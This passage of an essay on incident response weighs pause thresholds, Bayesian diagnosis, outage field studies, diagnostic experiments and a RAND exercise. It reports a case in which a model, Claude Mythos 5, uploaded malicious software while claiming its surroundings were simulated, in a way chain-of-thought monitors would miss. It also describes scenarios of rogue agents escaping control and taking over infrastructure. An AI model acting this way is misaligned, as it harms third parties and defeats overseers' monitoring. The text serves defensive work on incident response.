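Now suppose that pausing the agent's run until morning costs $50,000 but saves a net $20 million if the agent is responsible. The threshold is 50,000 divided by 20,050,000, or about 0.25%. The responders should pause the run, even though there is a 98% chance that the agent had nothing to do with the traffic. In 51 such cases, they would waste about $2.5 million on 50 needless pauses and save $20 million on the one that was needed. Without the evidence about timing, the probability that the agent is responsible would be 0.1%, which is below the threshold, and they should let the run continue.

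People may find this policy uncomfortable because they will nearly always seem to have been wrong. A manager who reviews the pauses one at a time will see 50 mistakes in 51 decisions. To judge the policy fairly, the manager has to look at the whole series, including the staff time spent handling so many pauses.

### One probability, several decisions

Each possible action has its own risks and benefits, so the same 2% probability can be more than enough to justify one action and far too little to justify another. Responders often overlook this when they argue about whether something "is" an attack or a runaway agent. The figures in this table are also invented.

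| Action | Cost if the agent is not the cause | Net benefit if it is | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an engineer read the agent's log | $500 | $2 million | 0.025% |
| Pause the agent's run | $50,000 | $20 million | 0.25% |
| Announce tonight that a model has escaped its sandbox | $3 million | $2 million | 60% |

Investigating takes little effort, so even a far-fetched idea can deserve half an hour of someone's time. A pause is more disruptive, but responders can reverse it. A public announcement is hard to take back and is the kind of public commitment that Weick described, and delaying it until morning may lose little of its benefit. Responders can justify a private call to the owner of the outside address on much weaker evidence, because a mistaken warning does little harm and the owner may be able to check its own systems.

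The thresholds also depend on the suspected cause. A human intruder may react to a partial lockout, so if responders suspect one, containing a single machine early may help much less, which would raise the threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper also covers whether a doctor should order a test before treating. A test is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. In the example, suppose that in 95% of cases where the agent was responsible, its log would contain the commands that sent the data. If an engineer finds no such commands in the log, the odds that the agent was responsible fall by a factor of about 20, and the probability returns to 0.1%. This is below the threshold for pausing, so the responders can let the run resume. A weaker check that only halved the odds would leave the probability at about 1%, still above the threshold. The responders would keep the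 run paused whatever the check showed, so they shouldn't delay the pause to carry it out.

Whether to read the log before or after pausing the agent depends on how fast the harm grows. Assuming, for simplicity, that the log settles the question, reading it first avoids a needless pause in 98% of cases, but in the other 2% the agent keeps running during the reading. At these odds, reading first is better as long as the delay would add less than about $2.5 million to the loss. Ten minutes of reading may well be worthwhile if data is leaving slowly, but probably isn't if an agent is already inside another company's systems.

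### Invented inputs

The numbers in this example are all made up, and responders in a real outage would have to guess most of theirs. They can still calculate how wrong their guesses would have to be to reverse the decision. Here, the odds that the agent is responsible are about 1 to 50, and the odds needed to justify a pause are C to B, or 1 to 400, which leaves an eightfold margin. With everything else unchanged, the pause would still be justified if agents caused only one in 8,000 such alerts, if the pause cost almost $400,000, or if it averted just over $2.5 million. But errors multiply, so the margin would be gone if the initial odds, the likelihood ratio and the averted loss were each half of what the responders assumed.

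A responder who starts from the wrong base rate can make an error larger than an eightfold margin. ENISA's figures are 8% for telecom incidents and 48% for all sectors, which differ by a factor of about 11 when converted to odds.

Costs are somewhat easier to estimate, at least for ordinary outages. In Uptime's 2025 survey, 57% of respondents said their last major outage cost more than $100,000, and one in five said their latest serious outage cost more than $1 million. Nobody has comparable figures for the harm a paused agent would have done if left running. This leaves the method open to abuse, because a large enough guess for B justifies almost any action. If someone on the call says the loss could be $20 billion, the threshold for a $50,000 pause drops to one in 400,000, and the team would have to pause for almost every alert.

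Organizations could limit this by agreeing on rough estimates of the losses before anyone has a particular alert to justify or dismiss. They would also have to decide whose losses to include. If an agent breaks into another company, the laboratory bears the losses from pausing it, but the other company may suffer most of the harm from the break-in. A team that counts only its own losses will set its threshold for acting too high.

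The method is probably most valuable because it makes people state their assumptions. Two engineers who disagree about pausing a run may find that they both think an agent is unlikely to be responsible but disagree about how much harm the pause would do. They could settle that by asking whoever owns the run.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Responders usually have several pieces of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, they can multiply all the likelihood ratios together only if the pieces are independent, meaning that once the true cause is known, seeing one would not make the others more likely. In the example, a second independent sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the probability from 2% to 29%. If the second sign is another dashboard that draws on the same log, the probability should stay at 2%.

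Two pieces of evidence can come from the same source without a responder noticing. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have caught its past incidents. They would have missed one in which the model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor relied on this claim. A responder might count the model's explanation and the absence of an alert as separate reassurances, although the second followed from the first. The smokejumpers at Mann Gulch made a similar mistake when they took one another's calm as evidence that they were safe.

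Signs that depend on each other can also exaggerate the case for alarm. One faulty clock could make a dozen log entries look suspicious. Responders can ask whether they would have expected each new sign anyway, given the signs they already had. If so, they should give it little extra weight.

### A cause missing from the list

Bayes' rule distributes probability only among the hypotheses that someone has listed. If the true cause is not on the list, its probability is zero, and multiplying by any likelihood ratio leaves it at zero. The calculation will instead favor the listed cause that best explains the evidence, even if it explains it poorly, much as the first investigators of the West Nile outbreak settled on St. Louis encephalitis.

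Suppose responders begin with a 90% chance of an ordinary fault and a 10% chance of an attack. They then find something that would turn up in one in 1,000 ordinary faults and one in 500 attacks. Bayes' rule gives 82% for a fault and 18% for an attack. The responders would feel fairly sure of a fault, although what they found would be rare under either explanation. The remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of these".

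Now suppose the responders had started with 89% for a fault, 10% for an attack and 1% for "none of these". They can't say exactly what an unknown cause would produce, but they might guess, very roughly, that it would produce a finding this strange one time in 20. The chance of a fault then falls to 56%, and the chance of "none of these" rises to 31%. Even with so rough a guess, the calculation behaves as a sensible engineer would want, because the chance of "none of these" rises when all the listed explanations fit the evidence badly and falls when one of them fits it well.

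How much probability to reserve for causes not on the list depends on how specific the list is. If it names specific faults, the Microsoft engineers' experience suggests that as much as a quarter may be reasonable. If it has only broad entries such as "ordinary fault" and "attack", the reserve should be far smaller, because "ordinary fault" already covers a full disk, even if the team has no guide for it. The 24% of incidents labelled "unknown" in ENISA's 2025 data are a poor guide to the size of the reserve, because engineers may have run out of time to find a familiar cause.

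Chen and colleagues built a version of this reserve into RCACopilot, their diagnosis software for the email service. It prompts a language model to choose the past incident most likely to share the current one's root cause, and the first option is "Unseen incident". The software scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that gives every incident equal weight, but only 0.53 on one that gives every category equal weight. Rare categories count for much more in the second measure, so the software was probably much worse at recognizing rare causes than common ones.

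The possibility that the cause is "none of these" does not suggest a particular repair, but it can still affect what responders do. The probability that matters for an action is the total for all the causes it would help with. Blocking the outside address at 02:40 would interrupt the traffic whether the sender was an agent, a thief with a stolen password or a faulty backup script, and it would probably work against most causes that nobody had listed. The combined probability of these causes may easily pass the threshold for blocking the address even if no single cause is likely enough to justify it.

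## Field studies of engineers diagnosing outages

Engineers spend most of an outage working out what is wrong. In *Demystifying the Fight Against Complexity*, Sruthi, Guo and colleagues (2024) sampled 20 failures of Google's cloud services. The failures took an average of 3.88 hours to resolve, and debugging took up about 62% of the time. Their wider study of live debugging found that engineers intervened in the running system about as often as they collected information from it. This fits Weick's view that people in a crisis learn a good deal by acting.

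A few researchers have reconstructed individual outages in much finer detail, which is possible because responders often work in different places and type their thoughts into a shared chat channel that records the time of each message. The chat log shows what people believed before anyone knew the cause, so it is less distorted by hindsight than a postmortem.

### The Etsy outage of December 4, 2014

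Allspaw (2015) reconstructed an outage at Etsy, an online marketplace, in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, his master's thesis at Lund University in Sweden. He worked at Etsy and served as its chief technology officer, so he had unusual access but was not an outsider.

Five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers responded to the outage. Allspaw gathered their chat transcripts, the alerts, the times of code changes, and records of which dashboards each person had opened. He then interviewed the engineers, using this material to prompt their memories. Researchers call this method process tracing.

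The outage came during the holiday shopping season. Logged-in customers saw a generic list of popular items on the homepage instead of items chosen for them. The team responsible for the page was in a conference room, just starting a lunchtime talk about it. A two-part online summary of the thesis, also called *Trade-offs under pressure*, gives most of these times.

| Time (p.m.) | What the engineers saw or did |
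|---|---|
| 1:06 | Reports of a faulty homepage arrive from several sources |
| 1:18 | Someone notices that requests for the page's sidebar have become much slower |
| 1:19 | The team discusses switching the sidebar off |
| 1:21 | An engineer posts a log line with an error code that means "bad request" |
| 1:24 | The team suspects a shop that the homepage is featuring |
| 1:28 | Errors from one internal request match the sidebar errors |
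| 1:32 | The errors all turn out to concern a single shop, which has closed |
| 1:36 | Someone finds a link to that shop in a company blog post that the sidebar displays |
| About 1:40 | An engineer who runs the blog joins, and the team decides to take the post down |
| 2:00 to 2:15 | The sidebar returns without its blog section |

An Etsy employee who owned the closed shop had written the blog post. Etsy's servers normally kept copies of recent answers to avoid fetching the same information twice, but they did not keep error messages. Every visit to the homepage therefore sent a new request for the closed shop.

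Allspaw drew a timeline of the diagnosis that places each hypothesis at the moment an engineer stated it. *Whispers in Chaos* (Reed, 2018) reproduced it for a conference audience. The timeline shows about a dozen hypotheses, though some refine earlier ones, and the online summary counts only five. The engineers suspected the outside network that delivers Etsy's pages, the equipment that spreads traffic among servers, the blog software, a change to the database, and several kinds of problem with a shop. The timeline also marks five observations, such as the error code, that engineers shared with one another and that proved critical.

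The engineers changed their minds often, but they looked for evidence for or against each hypothesis they stated. This matters because *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), the first part of the summary, describes a failure called "thematic vagabonding", in which people jump between ideas without examining any of them properly. De Keyser and Woods called the same failure "everything but that". None of the hypotheses on the map involved an attack, even though the outage happened during one of the busiest shopping periods of the year. Someone may have thought of an attack without typing it.

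### Looking for a recent change

Allspaw identified three rules of thumb that the engineers used to search for the cause. They first looked for a link between the trouble and recent changes to the software. When they found none, they widened the search to "any potential contributors imagined". To choose among these, they followed the idea that came to mind most easily, because the symptoms matched either a past event that had been hard to diagnose or a recent one.

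Looking for a recent change takes little effort, and it can also turn up causes that engineers would not have thought plausible, because they only need to notice that the timing fits. *What if everybody did everything right?* describes an incident in which hundreds of web servers hung so badly after a release that engineers considered cutting their power. One contributor was a change to the page styling that removed support for old browsers, which hardly anyone would have proposed as a reason for servers to hang.

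However, the search works only if the change is on the list. At Etsy, a list of software releases would not have included a closed shop or a blog post, so an engineer who found nothing in the releases would have been wrong to conclude that nothing had changed.

The other two heuristics are less favorable to unlikely causes. Widening the search to everything imaginable still misses any cause that none of the responders thinks of. When responders compare the outage with painful past incidents, they tend to consider a cause that has never occurred last. Favoring recent incidents is usually sensible, given how quickly the recurring faults at Microsoft's email service came back, but it can lead a team to suspect an unlikely cause for a poor reason. A team that has just been through a large attack may mistake an ordinary fault for another attack, as Cloudflare's engineers did in 2025.

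Where people look first also depends on their job. Chan and Cooper (2020), in *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, found that software developers were more likely to turn to logs, while reliability engineers checked measurements of the service's health for common patterns of failure. Longtime Google engineers stuck to the older tools they trusted. A team with both developers and reliability engineers should therefore search more widely than a team of the same size with only one of the two.

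### Causes that were old or somewhere else

In March 2017, SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, held a workshop in New York on how engineers cope with complex failures. About 20 people attended, and they wrote a report called STELLA. Each company presented an incident that its engineers had contained.

One incident began when someone changed an installation script to set up a single test server. The script also made several hundred other servers install a new version of Apache, the software that serves web pages, and the new version would not start. The servers updated in stages, so more of them failed while the team worked, and some of the monitoring tools failed because they needed Apache too. The site stayed up because the update process was broken on a few servers, which kept the old version. The engineers had believed that setting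 up one server could not affect the rest, so they could have seen this change on a list of recent changes and passed over it.

In another incident, a service that builds and tests software stalled. The team deleted dead machines, restarted everything and raised a limit on how much work could run at once. Restarts seemed to help twice, but the trouble came back. The engineers eventually suspected a message server run by an outside provider, which had recently had capacity problems in the same data center. The provider's console showed the server as healthy, and the provider told the team it was not to blame. The engineers moved to a new server anyway, and the service recovered. Unlike the Bluesky engineer who blamed an outside company, this team could test its suspicion, because moving to a new server would help only if the old one was part of the problem.

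In the remaining incident, even the simplest commands on a company's main server took minutes. Switching to a backup server helped until the backup slowed down as well. A downstream program that collected log messages had almost stopped accepting them. This would normally have done little harm, but an auditing tool, installed partly to help with postmortems, recorded every command engineers typed, and each command had to wait while the tool tried to write to the blocked log. The engineers did not consider a cause downstream of the server until late in the response.

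In all three incidents, the underlying weakness had been present for weeks or months before a minor event or nearly normal conditions triggered it. In such cases, a list of recent changes will at best lead responders to the trigger. If they undo the trigger, the service may recover while the weakness remains.

An AI agent acting within its permissions could leave even less for responders to find. In the invented alert from the training cluster, suppose a researcher had started the agent's run on Friday from an approved account. Responders would find no new release, edited firewall rule or strange login at 02:40 on Sunday. The only change would be in the commands the agent issued, and responders would have to read its log to see it.

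OpenAI's on-call staff had a different problem with the June 27 network scan. They found its source, and that reassured them. Responders who ask what changed can learn where odd behavior comes from, but they still have to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Surprise

The engineers in all three STELLA incidents discovered connections between parts of their systems that they had not known about. They often said, "I didn't know that it worked this way." SNAFUcatchers say this happens because nobody observes running software directly. Engineers see screens and type commands, and infer the rest from a mental picture that is incomplete and soon out of date.

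The report distinguishes situational surprise, which is compatible with what people already believe about how things work, from fundamental surprise, which refutes a basic belief. People can anticipate situational surprises and adjust their alarms to catch them, but fundamental surprises force them to revise beliefs that had served them well. SNAFUcatchers first call fundamental surprise the rarer kind, then call it frequent in information technology, without giving a count. The three incidents seem to fall between the two kinds, since the engineers were badly wrong about how certain programs were connected but did not have to change their idea of what a program might do. A responder who finds that the model under test has been attacking another company may have to change their ideas both of how programs are connected and of what a program might do.

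SNAFUcatchers also found that responders first searched quickly across the system for clues, and only then formed, tested and abandoned several explanations. Responders are most likely to notice an odd sign during this early search, because nobody is yet defending a diagnosis, though they may also know least then about which signs are odd.

The companies chose which of these incidents to present, all of them ended well, and none involved an attacker. That makes the incidents a useful contrast to the disasters Weick studied, but they can't show how often engineers overlook an exotic cause.

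### Hypotheses in the chat logs

Grayson's *Approaching Overload* (2019) presented results from a 2018 Ohio State University thesis. Members of the SNAFUcatchers consortium had donated records of their incidents, and Grayson chose four that involved overload and were hard to diagnose. She went through the chat logs several times, marking each event, new hypothesis, intervention, and change in how people thought the system worked.

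She charted each incident in three bands, with hypotheses at the top, unusual signals in the middle, and interventions at the bottom. Lines connect the signals to the hypotheses that responders formed. The hypotheses move above or below a "line of certainty" that roughly separates tentative ideas from those people acted on. The charts typically show responders considering several hypotheses at once, with the set changing as the incident went on. Sometimes later evidence overturned a hypothesis that responders had considered confirmed, which is a good reason to keep a written record of discarded explanations.

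Automation made the causes harder to see. Grayson lists four ways of coping with overload: drop some work, do it less thoroughly, bring in more resources, or postpone it. The human responders used all four, while the software mostly relied on the first two or three. When software does this, the service can look healthy while it is running out of capacity. SNAFUcatchers describe the same process, in which queues and spare machines absorb the trouble until they are full. The visible failure may then appear long after the cause and in a different component, so engineers who look for changes in the hour before the first alert could miss the cause.

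Grayson acknowledges that she had chat records but no direct records from the computers. The chat records also contain only what people were willing to type. An engineer who wonders about sabotage may say nothing for fear of looking foolish, so the charts probably leave out unlikely explanations more often than ordinary ones. Allspaw's interviews could recover some unspoken ideas, but only from people who by then knew the cause.

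Grayson suggested giving one team member the job of redirecting the search, or building a tool that tracks the hypotheses in the chat and prompts people to consider others. She had not tested either idea.

Allspaw, SNAFUcatchers and Grayson largely agree, but their studies are not independent. Etsy was a member of the SNAFUcatchers consortium, the consortium supplied Grayson's incidents, and both later studies built on Allspaw's thesis. Their agreement should therefore count for less than the same findings from three unconnected groups. Hochstein has asked academics for more case studies of software incidents, since the good research on incident response has come from safety science rather than software engineering.

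### Acting before the cause is known

At Etsy, the engineers agreed to switch off the sidebar before they knew what was wrong with it, which was easy because the team had built a switch for this situation. They also stopped all new software releases. Both actions took little effort and were easy to reverse, so by the reasoning behind action thresholds, the engineers needed little evidence to take them.

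Without such a switch, people tend to be more cautious when they don't know the cause. The engineers at the STELLA workshop judged an action much riskier when they did not know the cause or were only guessing at it. This caution is reasonable, but responders may hesitate longest over containment when the cause is new, which is when they know least about how much harm a delay could do.

Before changing the live system, Etsy's engineers trusted a colleague's review more than automated tests, and twice they did not wait for the tests to finish. This is Allspaw's fourth heuristic, and his survey of 32 people suggested that the habit was not limited to this outage. One engineer explained that restoring old code felt safer than adding new code because the old code had already run on the live site. Peer review is quick and catches mistakes, but it means that an engineer with a strange theory, who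 can usually read a log to test it without anyone's consent, has to persuade someone before trying a fix based on it.

Responders may also worry about how their decisions will look later. SNAFUcatchers found that people readily criticize a decision to sacrifice one goal for another, especially when it works, because the disaster it prevented never happens. A company that stays closed for a morning because its systems might be in the wrong state has a visible loss and no evidence that closing prevented a worse one. In heavily regulated businesses, staff can also face pressure to declare what kind of incident they have before they understand it.

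### The cost of calling in another expert

The obvious way to widen a narrow search is to bring in people with different knowledge. Laura Maguire, an Ohio State researcher who also worked with the consortium, studied the drawbacks of doing this.

In one outage she describes, some of a service's more than 77,000 users began reporting errors at 9:22 a.m. A minute later, five responders were checking logs and dashboards. Within seven minutes they had proposed eight hypotheses and discarded five. By the ten-minute mark, ten people were responding and had asked the support teams of three other services for help.

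To add a responder, someone has to work out which skill is missing, find someone awake who has it, contact them, and wait for a reply. The newcomer may then need permission to use the tools, and will need to know what has happened so far. These tasks are easy on a quiet day, but during an outage they fall on the people who are trying to diagnose it. Chat makes the briefing harder because newcomers have to scroll through hundreds of messages to find out which explanations the team is still considering. Hochstein has a similar complaint about shared documents, where newcomers can't tell which parts are out of date.

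Responders adapt by moving the difficult thinking to a private channel, where nobody interrupts them with questions. Maguire defends this as a reasonable way to cope and objects to postmortems that treat it as a breach of procedure. But it leaves everyone else unaware of how the diagnosis is going, so someone outside the channel who knows about an odd dependency may not realize that it matters. An incident commander is supposed to prevent such gaps, but Maguire found that the commander can become a bottleneck when events move quickly, because following the technical details and directing people are each demanding jobs.

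Specialists with scarce skills often arrive late for these reasons. Exotic causes pose an additional problem because teams call the expert whom their current hypothesis suggests. In the Etsy timeline, the engineer who ran the blog joined at about 1:40, a few minutes after the others had traced the errors to a blog post. A team that doesn't suspect a cause won't call the person who would recognize it. Similarly, nobody investigating the human encephalitis cases in New York had thought to ask a zoo pathologist.

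SNAFUcatchers also saw experts notice an incident and join without being asked, while others followed along in case something else went wrong. Shared audio channels made this easier in NASA's mission control during the space shuttle program, because colleagues who were not yet involved could listen to the controllers and catch up without interrupting anyone.

In O'Reilly's *Richard Cook and David Woods on successful anomaly response*, the two safety researchers describe how mission control also treated every discrepancy as an anomaly until someone showed otherwise, because weak early signals are easy to dismiss. This did not always protect the crews. *Treating uncertainty as a first-class concern* (2023) discusses a comparison by Jennifer Watts-Englert and David Woods of two shuttle missions, one successful and one that ended in tragedy. Engineers on the successful mission used what the researchers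 call cooperative advocacy to bring different perspectives into the response, and those on the other mission did not. Two missions can differ in many ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

A large website could not follow mission control's rule of investigating every discrepancy across all its systems, because its measurements vary from moment to moment. SNAFUcatchers warn that chasing ordinary variation wastes time and attention. The rule is more practical for a few systems where a missed sign would be especially harmful, provided that someone has time to investigate.

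## Experiments and exercises on diagnosis under uncertainty

Researchers who study real outages can't rerun them with different engineers, so they can't tell whether others would have found the same cause sooner. Experimenters can give dozens of people the same problem and count how many solve it. Some of the most relevant experiments come from medicine and intelligence analysis, where people also have to explain something puzzling from incomplete evidence.

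### Anesthesia trainees and a blocked tube

In *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph (2003) put 39 anesthesia residents through the same simulated emergency. Each doctor took over the care of a 29-year-old woman, played by a computer-controlled mannequin, who urgently needed her appendix out. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall because too little air was reaching her lungs. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too small a dose of the paralyzing drug could have explained this, but there was evidence against each of them. The real cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube, a fairly common problem that the residents had learned about in training.

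Rudolph tracked what the doctors said about their diagnoses, tests and treatments as they worked, and reviewed the video with them afterward. The doctors fell into four groups. The table's middle columns show averages.

| Group | Doctors | Diagnoses considered | Different steps taken for a diagnosis | Doctors who solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
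| Jumped between diagnoses | 17 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Tested and revised | 9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 7 |

The fixated doctors settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and returned to it an average of 10 times. The largest group, 17 doctors, jumped between untested ideas, which the Etsy engineers had avoided doing. Rudolph called this diagnostic vagabonding. These doctors considered about one more diagnosis than the successful group but took fewer than half as many steps to check each one. The usual advice for avoiding fixation, to consider more alternatives, would not have helped them.

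This makes it harder to judge responders by how many ideas they have. In the outage that Maguire described, engineers proposed eight hypotheses and discarded five within seven minutes. Those numbers don't show whether the engineers tested the five, which would be good work, or only lost interest in them, which would be vagabonding.

Rudolph grouped the doctors using the same recordings, and partly by how thoroughly they tested their ideas, so the table does not prove that thorough testing caused the successes. The blocked tube was also an ordinary fault, so the experiment shows that trained people under pressure often miss a cause they know about. They would presumably do worse with one they had never seen.

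### Acting to produce evidence

Rudolph and two colleagues then built a computer model of how a doctor could end up in each group. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) described the model in detail, and *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) presented the theory to management scholars.

In the model, the doctor works through the standard steps for the leading diagnosis while interpreting the new evidence that each completed step produces. That interpretation makes the diagnosis seem more or less plausible. Meanwhile, an alternative gains plausibility for as long as the patient fails to improve. If the alternative overtakes the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and has to start its steps from the beginning.

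The simulated doctor has some confirmation bias, so the more plausible the leading diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new evidence. In the main simulations, the first three diagnoses that come to mind are wrong and the fourth is right. A strongly biased doctor never gives up the first one. A doctor with very little bias reaches the right diagnosis but switches to the next idea before enough supporting evidence arrives. A moderately biased doctor stays with each diagnosis long enough to test it, drops the three wrong ones and keeps the fourth.

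Acting quickly can make up for a lack of confidence in a diagnosis. Morrison and colleagues took the simulated doctor who abandons the right diagnosis and varied only the time needed to take steps, from one minute to 16. The faster doctors settled on the right diagnosis, while the slower ones rejected it. Weick had argued that people often have to act to understand. In the model, they also have to act quickly enough for the evidence to arrive before they give up on the diagnosis.

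The model also partly supports both sides of the dispute about committing early. A little stubbornness helps because it keeps people testing, but too much stops them from learning from the tests. Morrison and colleagues expect vagabonding to be most likely when the stakes and urgency are high, information comes slowly, and there are many plausible explanations, especially if the problem is new to the people solving it. These conditions fairly describe an unprecedented outage. The researchers warn that training people to avoid fixation may make vagabonding more common.

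This work fits a theory to data from 39 doctors but does not test it. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to rule out other models, and that slowing the flow of new ideas would produce fixation just as well as stronger bias does. The most important limitation for exotic causes is that, in the theory, the right diagnosis always comes to mind eventually. Moving it earlier or later in the sequence gave similar results, but a responder may never think of it, in which case fast testing would only rule out wrong explanations.

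### Analysts and the Ariane 501 failure

Some people fail because they stop looking too soon. Patterson, Woods and colleagues (2001), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst*, asked ten professional intelligence analysts to explain why Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket exploded on its first flight in June 1996 and to describe the immediate consequences. The analysts had 7 to 30 years of experience, but none had followed the Ariane 5 program. They thought aloud as they searched a set of about 2,000 documents by keyword, in sessions of three to four hours.

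An official inquiry had already established the answer. Engineers had reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4, and one of the new rocket's speed readings was too large for the software to handle. Both guidance units shut down, and the flight computer processed their diagnostic messages as flight data.

The detailed results cover eight analysts, who narrowed their searches to between 22 and 419 documents, opened between four and 29, and relied mainly on one to four. The researchers had identified nine documents as especially informative. The four analysts who relied on at least one of these worked for 78 minutes on average and opened about 22 documents, while the other four worked for 32 minutes and opened seven. The researchers checked the analysts' briefings against 20 points about the accident and found six inaccurate statements from the quicker group and at most one from the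 slower group (one according to the report's text, none according to its table).

One of the quicker analysts stopped after 32 minutes because, judging by the remaining titles, no one would have "any different opinions". This analyst had already opened two documents with incompatible accounts of why the rocket swerved, and gave no sign of noticing the conflict. In the briefing, the analyst repeated the wrong account and wrote that the rocket's scientific satellite program was finished, as early news stories had said, although later ones reported that all four satellites would be rebuilt. Another analyst read the same two accounts, saw that they could not both be true, and chose the one with better and more recent sourcing.

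Patterson and colleagues studied eight people and could not show that stopping early caused the errors, because careful people may both read longer and make fewer mistakes. They examined nine other explanations involving skill and experience and found little support for them. The two groups had almost the same average experience, about 11 years.

The researchers were surprised by how seldom the analysts weighed one hypothesis against another. The documents already contained interpretations of the evidence, so the analysts mostly weighed sources. Responders are in a similar position when they read another team's summary or a provider's status page. Several summaries may agree only because they repeat the same early guess.

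The rocket also rolled unexpectedly during its ascent because of a mechanical problem separate from the software failure. Two ordinary faults can occur close together, so responders can't assume that an anomaly their diagnosis doesn't explain means the diagnosis is wrong, or that the anomaly has an exotic cause.

### Scoring evidence against every explanation

Intelligence agencies have long taught a method that is supposed to prevent such mistakes, called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it to make analysts consider explanations they might otherwise neglect. Analysts list every plausible hypothesis across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. They set aside evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well. Finally, they choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against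 it, check whether different assumptions would change that choice, and note what future observations could change their minds.

This reasoning is sensible, since evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial questions because it leaves a record of how analysts reached their judgment. Some early evidence supports it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Robert Folker of the US Air Force compared the method with less formal approaches in 2000 and found that it had a significant advantage. Lehner and Adelman's *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* tested it on 24 people and found that it reduced bias among those without experience as analysts but not among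 those with it, who were less biased to begin with.

The later trials are discouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to half a day of training in the method or to none. The analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe was the one with a 30% share, with a probability of 46%.

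| What the analysts did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which evidence best distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

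The trained analysts followed more of the practices recommended for careful analysis, but were no more accurate than the untrained ones. Both groups did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Neither group showed much of the bias that the method is meant to correct, since only one trained analyst and four untrained ones relied solely on supporting evidence.

Neglecting base rates would matter a great deal in an outage. The method has no step for them, so it would initially treat a runaway agent and a bad configuration as equally likely. It may even favor exotic hypotheses, because a vague one such as "an agent did something strange" is consistent with almost any log entry, so little evidence counts against it.

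Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis, so its defenders could object that the test was unfair. Dhami and colleagues answer that people use the method this way in practice. Even the British defense ministry's handbook tells analysts to add up scores for how well the evidence fits. That answer is reasonable for anyone deciding whether to train a team, but it leaves open whether the method would work if people followed it.

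Other experimenters also failed to find a benefit. Martha Whitesmith tested the version taught to British intelligence staff, using a scenario based on intelligence about Iraqi weapons. It had no statistically significant effect on the share of participants who showed confirmation bias or the share whose judgments depended on the order of the evidence. Her sample was so small that she would have missed a medium-sized benefit more than half the time. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave a criminal case to 191 law students. Both the students who were taught the method and those who weren't chose more questions that could clear the suspect than could incriminate him, so there was little bias to remove. Only about a third of the students taught the method reported using the grid.

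These trials provide little evidence on whether the method helps people think of causes they would otherwise miss, which is the benefit responders would want most. The tribe exercise gave participants all four hypotheses, and nearly everyone in both groups listed them. Dhami and colleagues also reviewed earlier research on 27 junior engineers, in which those using the method did not consistently produce more hypotheses than those using one of two other techniques. Still, a grid of live and discarded explanations could help engineers who join an outage late. On this evidence, responders should use the grid to keep track of their ideas and ignore the score.

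Statistical methods did better. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) took the analysts' probabilities from the tribe experiment, adjusted them to obey basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, and averaged them across analysts. This reduced the error by 61%. An incident commander could do something similar by asking each responder privately for rough probabilities before the group discussion. Averaging would not help with a cause nobody had listed, but an engineer might privately share a suspicion that they were too embarrassed to type into the chat.

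### An attack with no known author

The American research organization RAND has run an exercise in which an AI agent really was the cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, the first in spring 2025. The sessions had 50 participants in all, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president.

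In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

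Before the confirmation, players treated a rogue AI as one suspect among several, along with China and terrorists. They especially wanted to know whether China was involved, because they saw the responses to the three possibilities as mutually exclusive. They considered an attack by China an act of war that called for preemptive moves around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition, and if an AI had escaped control, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks.

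This adds a consequence that can be overlooked when using the simple formula for an action threshold. If the United States mobilized against China and an AI turned out to be responsible, the United States would have wasted resources on the mobilization and alienated a country whose help it needed. A laboratory could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if it publicly accused another company of an attack and then needed that company's logs.

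The players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these "no-regret" options, although isolating a data center can cut off people who depend on it. The idea is still sound, because such actions, like blocking the outside address in the invented alert, help with several possible causes at once.

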